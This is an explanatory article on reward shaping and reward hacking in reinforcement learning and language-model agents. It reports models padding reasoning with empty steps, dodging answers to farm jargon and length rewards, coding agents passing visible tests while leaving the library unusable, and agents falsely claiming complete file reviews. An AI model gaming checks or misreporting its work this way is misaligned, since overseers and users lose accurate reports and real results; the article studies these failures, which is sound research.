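A reward for a correct result arrives only at the end of a task. When success is rare, an agent may fail hundreds of times before it gets any reward, and even a success does not show which of its actions helped. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a simulated cyclist that turns the handlebars back and forth and gets a penalty when the bicycle falls over. It is very hard to tell which turns caused the fall and which helped. With this penalty as its only feedback, the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

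Language models have the same difficulty with long tasks. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If developers use GRPO with groups of eight attempts per task, all eight fail 99% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. A reward for each completed step would give it something to learn from in almost every group. Researchers call this use of extra rewards for progress "reward shaping".

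### A cyclist and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned points while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture on reward shaping, quotes the researchers' explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

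OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

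The rewards for hitting targets and for riding towards a goal both failed because the agent could earn them repeatedly without getting any closer to finishing. Both actions are reasonable signs of progress for someone trying to finish.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer chooses a progress measure Φ, called a potential, which gives a number to every state the agent can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

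γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward on the next step counts compared with the same reward now. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in progress, so moving backwards costs as much as moving forwards earned.

The table compares this rule with a flat reward of 1 per step, for an agent that rides around a loop of four junctions. The progress values at the junctions are 0, 1, 2 and 1, and γ is 1.

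| Move | Progress | Flat reward | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second junction | 0 → 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second to third | 1 → 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Third to fourth | 2 → 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fourth to first | 1 → 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 0 → 0 | +4 | 0 |

If reaching the goal is worth 10, an agent with the flat reward earns more than that in three laps and can keep riding. If the agent is instead rewarded for the change in its progress, its total from any number of complete laps is zero.

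The cancellation also works with discounting. The extra rewards on a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The rule therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any extra reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

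If a task ends, its final state should also have a potential of zero, however the task ended. Suppose Φ counts the completed steps of a six-step plan and γ is 1. An agent that completes five steps earns 5 points. If it then gives up, the move to the final state deducts those points, and its total is zero. Without that deduction, it would keep five of the six possible points for an unfinished task. An agent that completes all six steps also loses its points, but it receives the reward for success.

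The rule allows designers to reward milestones. In one example that Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. If the whole trip takes about 40 moves, each flag raises the potential by 8. The state records which flags the agent already has, so the agent cannot collect the same flag twice. The ideal potential would be the total reward that the best policy could still earn from each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. In simple settings, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a potential has the same effect as giving the agent initial estimates of each state's value. These estimates guide where the agent looks first, and it can still learn that they are wrong.

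The guarantee covers only the designer's original reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A potential-based version would have stopped the boat from gaining reward by circling, but the designer would still have needed another reward to make finishing the race worthwhile.

### Scoring each step of a model's reasoning

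A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning, given the question and the steps before it. Developers train such models on steps labelled right or wrong, either by people or automatically. One automatic method has a language model continue the solution from a step eight times, and labels the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

These scores are useful for choosing among finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model to pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH collection. The model's choices were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt.

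Reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards an answer earns, so if every step has a positive score, a longer answer can earn more even when its steps are worthless. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a model in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their reward was 5 for a correct final answer plus a score of at most 1 for each step. A correct solution with five steps scoring 0.95 each would earn 9.75, while a wrong answer with 100 steps scoring 0.12 each would earn 12.

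The policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, learned to write this kind of answer. When the researchers asked it for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 but contained no mathematics. Later steps contained only an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". Each of these scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and the whole answer scored 146. The automatic labels may be part of the cause. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so the labelling method would often count it as correct.

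Gao and colleagues tried two fixes, Clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. No step can then have a positive reward, so adding steps can never raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. Most of the scores cancel in the total, as they do under the rule of Ng and colleagues, but the first step's score remains, and the model can influence it. Delta therefore removes the reward for repetition but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always takes its most probable token.

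| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell even further later. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than a point. Two more obvious remedies, a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the reward by length, could still favour repetitive solutions over correct ones in tests on artificial examples.

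### Judging a solution by its worst step

Process reward models usually choose among finished answers by their lowest step score, since a single wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should also use the lowest score. Suppose the four steps of a wrong solution score 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. If reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, the first step gets 1.0, and training may make it more common even though the solution failed. If the minimum replaces the sum, every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.4, and the last step gets 0. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum, so padding a solution does not increase its reward.

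In one example, the early steps planned the solution and scored well, but the later steps contained mistakes. Summing the scores made the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve the problem, so it could learn to plan indefinitely without ever solving anything.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training on the minimum score was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps.

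| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Problems with known answers | Average over five tests | 2023 AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Verified answers only | all 8,000 | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Lowest step score only | none | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Lowest step score and verified answers | about 800 | 53.3% | 82.5% |

The paper gives an average of 49.3% for step scores alone, but its five results average 48.3%. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from 40 problems from the AMC, an American competition. On the other four tests, all three trained models averaged 45% to 46%. But the combination also did best on two other Qwen models, by two to four points, and needed far fewer known answers than training on verified answers alone.

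Those known answers were necessary for stability. Without them, the model began exploiting the step scores at around step 270. The share of right answers fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. The model replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening did not depend on whether a solution followed. A different way of calculating the average used for comparison had penalised answers with more steps, so the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which trained models either added many correct but unnecessary steps or used extremely few, and neither change made their answers more accurate.

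Training could still collapse even when the answers were known. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check, which covered only the final result.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons given in the company's report: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, a step reward that comes from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the reward model needs retraining. For reasoning, DeepSeek used rules that checked the final answer and its format. It did use a reward model for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that model's score rising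 during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

*Cliff* (2026) offers a more cautious way to reward steps, based on where a solution first goes wrong. The text before the first mistake in a wrong answer may receive a share of the credit that a right answer gets for each token. If the share is too large, a long wrong answer can earn more than a short right one. In the researchers' data, right answers were about 30% of the maximum length. A right answer of 300 tokens at full credit would earn about the same as a wrong one with 1,000 valid tokens at 30%, so the share has to stay below 0.3. It has to be close to zero to ensure that a wrong answer never gains from having more text before the first mistake, and the main experiments set it to zero. The drawback is that the model gets no credit for reasoning correctly for longer before it makes a mistake, which is much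 of what step rewards are meant to encourage.

### Agents that use tools

The steps of an agent's work are often easier to identify than steps of reasoning, because each one is an action such as opening a page or running a command. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of web forms. If a model earns points just for filling in a field, it learns to fill in fields repeatedly without submitting the form. The guide recommends gating, which means rewarding steps only when the agent achieves the real goal. Gating removes the reward for unfinished work, but also much of the early feedback. In the ten-step task above, 99% of groups would still contain no rewards.

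Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, instead reduced the weight of the step reward during training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers by choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn of the agent's work. The score for the finished result came from a comparison with the real trailer, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, or from both, depending on the task.

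At first the step rewards improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later it began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. The step reward kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks and its results got worse. The reward could not have risen just because the agent took more steps, since the method compared each turn's score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts. The agent more often took turns that scored well individually, whether or not they helped to finish the trailer.

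The best schedule kept the step reward at full weight for 20 of the 50 training updates, then reduced it to zero over the next ten. On tasks from six films that the agent had not seen in training, the average score was 0.284 before training, 0.413 after training with rewards for results alone, and 0.447 after training with this schedule. When the step reward's weight stayed constant, the agent did worse than with rewards for results alone on three of the four kinds of task.

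Step rewards helped most with sound and transitions, the longest task, which took more than 60 turns on average. Rewarding results alone raised the score on this task from 0.152 to 0.201, adding a constant step reward raised it to 0.239, and adding a declining one instead raised it to 0.293. This fits the original reason for rewarding steps, which is that feedback at the end is least informative on long tasks. But the score for sound and transitions came entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of the result. Step rewards helped much less on the two tasks that a program scored against the real trailer. They raised the score for ordering shots by at most 0.052 and did not improve the score for choosing them.

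### Legal answers without an answer

Developers can also reward features of the text that make it look like careful work. In one test in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and earned rewards only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, but its accuracy to only 1.1 times.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did something similar with legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no question from a benchmark called LegalBench. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer:

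reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each quantity was measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three in either direction. During training this reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The researchers also recorded a true reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer), which stayed close to zero.

The line stayed flat even though the responses changed greatly. Right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out before training, but after training most responses contained no answer.

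| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

One question was about a contract clause that keeps the rest of an agreement valid if one provision turns out to be unlawful. The untrained model correctly wrote "Answer: Yes". The trained model explained the clause and the legal principle behind it for 203 words, without citations or jargon, but never answered the question.

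Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but their evidence also supports a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. By the end of training, responses averaged exactly 256 tokens. Since the answer was supposed to come last, the limit may have cut it off. They acknowledge this and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. They also present a proof that not answering is the best response to such a reward, but it shows only that the reward gives no reason to answer. A response with an answer would score just as well if it had the same length and style.

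The experiment does not show whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. The model was right in 65.7% of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, compared with 55.6% before training. With so few answers, however, the true rate could be from 49% to 79%. In a smaller test during the same training run, only one of five answers was right.

A check on the citations did not help, because it tested only whether a case name had the right form. All 12 names it found in the smaller test passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a database of real cases, asking for the answer first, and ending the reward for length well before the token limit. They also suggest rewarding correct answers, but a small bonus would not be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training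 averaged about 1.0, so a short correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to match a long response that answered nothing.

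## Letting a critic decide while the model works

A critic can change what the user receives without changing the model's parameters. It may pick one of several finished answers, send work back for revision, or interrupt a run that seems to be failing. Picking and revising push outputs towards a high score from the critic, as training does. Interrupting has a different risk, which is that it can spoil work that was going well.

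### Picking the highest-scored answer

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a model, called a verifier, trained to estimate whether solutions to school arithmetic problems were right. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. At test time, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. The system did slightly better than single attempts by a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

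Accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches found wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scored highly. They got better results by letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that a wrong solution with an exceptionally high score had only one vote. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

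A small example shows how a useful scorer can produce this rise and fall. Suppose it ranks all the answers a model might give. Answers in the bottom half of the ranking are right 40% of the time and those in the top half 80%, except for the top 1%, which are mostly polished mistakes and right only 20% of the time. If the system returns the highest-ranked of n candidates, its accuracy is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ

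This gives 59% for one candidate, 76% for six, 42% for 100 and 20% for 500. With six candidates, the system usually avoids the bottom half and rarely encounters a polished mistake, but with 500 it almost always encounters one.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example were right 90% of the time, accuracy would drop to 24% with 500 candidates and then climb to almost 90% with 50,000. But a single peak does match what Cobbe and colleagues saw and the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted for reward models.

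Khalaf and colleagues offer HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak. It needs true scores as well as the scorer's, so someone has to verify a sample of answers first. They also recommend a softer selection method that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three candidates score 1, 2 and 4, the top one is picked 84% of the time when λ is 1 and 63% when λ is 0.5. Lowering λ reduces the optimisation pressure from the same candidates.

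The scorer's errors limit every method of selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured those errors on the answers a model ordinarily gives. They proved that, in the worst case, the selected answer falls short of an ideal one by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

where C, the coverage, is large when the model rarely writes the ideal answer. If it does so once in 100 attempts, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, no method can then guarantee a shortfall below 0.25. A scorer that looks accurate on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to rare, excellent ones.

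In the same paper, best-of-n's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose and then fell for several base models as the researchers added candidates. Their alternative limits how strongly the system can favour answers the base model rarely writes, and its accuracy did not fall. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes another such method, but also shows that plain best-of-n is already optimal for win rate (how often the chosen answer beats a rival) if developers choose n well. The new method has its own parameter to tune, so the researchers who proposed it expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

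A wrong program can also be selected because the tests have gaps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research in which false positives from unit tests capped the benefit of repeated attempts, so the best number of attempts was often small. The gaps are worse when the tests come from a model that shares the programmer's misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a selector chose among 64 programs using tests that a model had written under a false premise. Because extra tests mostly missed the same cases, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by only 2.6 points on another.

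Selection works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An agent may need to read dozens of web pages to find an obscure fact but only a few to confirm it. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), effort spent on a verifier raised accuracy faster than effort spent on more searching. With eight candidates per question, the open model GLM-4.5 reached 42% on BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research.

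### Revising until the critic approves

A model can also improve a single answer over several rounds. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. A second copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people scored each version without seeing the others.

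With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters scored the original essays similarly. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The inflation arose during the exchange between writer and judge. When the researchers showed another copy of GPT-3.5 one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the judge's general taste in essays does not explain the gap.

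To find out which part of the exchange mattered, Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see.

| Rounds the writer saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The two mixed settings included more history than the first setting but showed no significant gap, so the amount of history cannot be the whole cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model reading the same conversation misread the criteria in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge wrongly rates as improvements. They did not test a writer and judge based on different models, so their results don't show whether the shared model matters as much as the shared conversation.

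GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in later rounds. Pan and colleagues cite two other experiments from the same period. In one, repeatedly revising tweets for engagement made them more toxic. In the other, models increasingly inflated the scores of their own revisions. They also cite evidence that repeated revision substantially improves code. No one seems to have published a repeat of the essay experiment with human raters and newer models, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

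### Coding tools that check their own goals

Several coding agents now work in a loop until a model decides they have reached the user's goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains how the /goal command does this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user writes a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a separate small model receives the condition and the conversation so far, then decides whether the agent has met the condition, should continue or can never succeed.

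According to Anthropic, this evaluator cannot run commands, read files or call tools, and "can only judge what Claude has already surfaced in the conversation". It can read the test output if Claude has run the tests, but if Claude has only written that they pass, it has no way to check. The documentation therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, and to say how Claude should prove them, for example by showing that the test command finished without an error. It also suggests adding constraints, such as leaving other test files unmodified.

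Users who want a real check can have a script decide when Claude may stop, or use a second agent that reads files and runs commands for up to 50 turns. Anthropic describes the agent option as experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the model that does the work also decides whether it is finished. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that Codex can run tests and benchmarks, and that its instructions require it to compare the goal with concrete evidence before marking it complete. If the goal is a response time below 120 milliseconds, an improvement from 180 to 135 is not enough. Claude Code's evaluator did not do the work it judges, but it can't gather evidence itself and depends on the other model to show it.

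Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Codex tended to skip parts of a program even when told to read all of it. The security firm built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, so it no longer has to rely on Codex's claim to have finished. It also asks Codex to look for lazy ways of meeting a goal, and rules them out before the run starts.

A loop can truly meet its condition and still produce something useless. MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* describes a loop that built a space shooter from a triangle, a dot and three pixels for stars. The game passed every automatic check. Crosley's *The Check Becomes the Spec* summarises a more controlled experiment by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, who asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library and graded the results with 222 tests. Agents that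 could see the tests scored almost perfectly, but they had put the tested behaviour in a demonstration page and left the library unusable or missing. Without access to the tests, agents delivered an unfinished library, and their low scores reflected this.

### Interrupting runs that seem likely to fail

A critic can also monitor an agent and interrupt it when it predicts failure. Suppose an agent would succeed in 70 of 100 runs if left alone. The critic flags 24 of the 30 runs that would fail and 14 of the 70 that would succeed, so it predicts 80 of the 100 outcomes correctly. Interrupting the flagged runs makes 5 succeed that would have failed, and 7 fail that would have succeeded. The agent now succeeds in 68 runs, two fewer than without the critic.

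Better prediction would help only a little, because predicting that a run will fail does not provide a way to fix it. If a critic flagged all 30 failing runs and no others, then at the same rescue rate, interrupting them would save about 6, for a total of 76 successful runs.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d

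where p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r is the share of those that interruption rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. In the example, these are 30%, 17% and 10%. Interruption helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d), which here is 37.5%. If the agent failed half the time and the other two rates stayed the same, the critic would raise success by about 3 points.

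The researchers trained a small critic on steps from agents' runs, labelled by whether the run succeeded. Its overall AUROC, here the chance that a step from a failing run gets a higher risk score than one from a successful run, was 0.936. In live use, the critic could intervene up to three times per task, either by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning. The researchers tested each intervention with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four variants. The table compares the agents' success rates without the critic and with the best variant.

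| Agent's model | Critic's AUROC | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (research tasks) | ALFWorld (household simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Choosing the best of four variants after seeing the results biases the comparison in the critic's favour, but the critic still did not improve any model on HotPotQA or GAIA. It helped slightly on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed and so had few successes to lose. The largest gain there, 2.8 points, was close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

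In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, interruption ruined 11 of Qwen's runs and rescued 7. For one question, the agent had to name a Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without interruption, it immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. In all the cases of harm that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. MiniMax often got stuck in repeated interruptions, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

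Most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. Qwen answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when the researchers interrupted it equally often but at random. Even if the critic had stepped in only on runs that would fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. No real critic chooses perfectly, so the actual gain would be smaller, but choosing between finished runs doesn't disrupt either one.

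Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without interruption, to estimate the rates of failure, rescue and ruin. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interruption rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. Interruption should therefore help when more than 82% of runs fail, and the full test confirmed the predicted gain. However, the ruin rate came from few runs, because only about 11% had succeeded. The paper's pooled counts for the other two benchmarks are also hard to reconcile with its measured success rates, which are safer evidence. The counts show 58 rescued and 13 ruined runs for GLM, which would be a clear gain, but no variant improved GLM's success rate on either benchmark.

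### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

A critic can predict failure well without detecting anything wrong in the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Predictors that read an agent's work up to its 20th step reached an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Once the study controlled for the issue's difficulty and the model's overall ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions. The predictors were simple text classifiers and a small language model, so a more capable critic might detect more.

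A retry helps only when the run was unlucky. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A critic that only recognises hard issues would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.90. But it would flag the failures on hard issues, where a retry works only 10% of the time, and miss those on easy issues, where a retry would work 90% of the time. Recognising hard tasks may also explain part of the high score of Vasudev and colleagues' critic, since they tested it on steps from only 21 tasks and compared runs across those tasks.

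Unlucky runs are common enough to be worth finding. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. But a critic must be able to tell an unlucky run from a hopeless one to trigger useful retries.

Predicting failure can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs, though it also flagged 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For saving money, it does not matter whether a run is failing because of bad luck or a hard task.

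### A critic trained on code that people kept

The strongest result in favour of critics comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a critic with 4 billion parameters on about 150,000 pieces of work a coding agent did at users' request. For 4% of these, they could calculate code survival, the share of the lines the agent added or changed that remained in the final version people accepted. Another model labelled nearly all the work for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood requests and frustrated replies from the user. The critic learned to predict both these features and code survival.

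The researchers then had the critic choose among eight finished attempts at each SWE-bench issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic's choice passed the tests 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

| Critic's training | Success when choosing among eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 45.6% |
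| Real-world code survival, without the 24 features | 63.6% |
| Real-world code survival and the 24 features | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs did worse than chance, even though it was also tested on a benchmark. The critic trained without the 24 features beat a random choice among four attempts by 7.0 points for Sonnet but did 8.1 points worse than a random choice for Opus. The full critic beat a random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Its gain on the combined set was much larger, at 15.9 points, so part of that gain may have come from recognising which model wrote an attempt. The 15.9 points also apply only to issues where the choice mattered, and amount to about 4.7 points across all 500 issues.

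This critic's AUROC on the benchmark was only 0.62, far below the 0.94 of the critic whose interruptions did so much damage. The main difference is that this critic chose among finished attempts, so it could make a bad choice but could not turn a correct program into a wrong one. The optimisation pressure was also low, with only eight candidates, from models not trained to raise the critic's scores. Success was also measured by tests the critic did not control.

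Wang and colleagues also used the critic to accept the first attempt that scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection, with an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight. This gain is harder to interpret because the critic trained only on benchmark runs gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts.

In a further experiment, the critic selected examples for training another coding model. That model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench issues before training, 47.8% after training on the critic's selection and 50.4% after training on examples whose code had survived intact.

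## Agents that report work as finished

A coding agent usually ends its work with a report of what it changed, what it checked and whether the task is done, and many users read little else. Researchers call it overclaiming when an agent reports work, or a degree of completion, that contradicts the log of every command it ran and their full output. Anyone with the log can therefore test for overclaiming without guessing what the agent intended or judging how good its work was.

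### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each of its five tasks, an agent is told to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files and listed the exact lines an agent would need to read to find each one.

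| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of a company's server set-up | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A permission check that covers only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step in a proof |
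| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup that reports success while failing |

The tasks were long but feasible. Even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. The instructions did not encourage cheating, and the agents were asked to say how they had scoped their review.

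Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. The proprietary models used their makers' coding tools, and four open models used Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

A program then searched all the output from the agent's tools. It counted a file as touched if the output included at least one line unique to that file. This standard is generous, because a single such line in a list of search results is enough. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

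For each incomplete run, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's report and the list of files it had touched. The judge decided whether the report claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or did not mention it. It did not have to work out what the agent had done, which is where judges are most easily misled. The researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed completeness or left out the gap, and the researchers count both as misleading.

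The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs. In these 774 incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. They therefore misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that misled the user |
|---|---|---|
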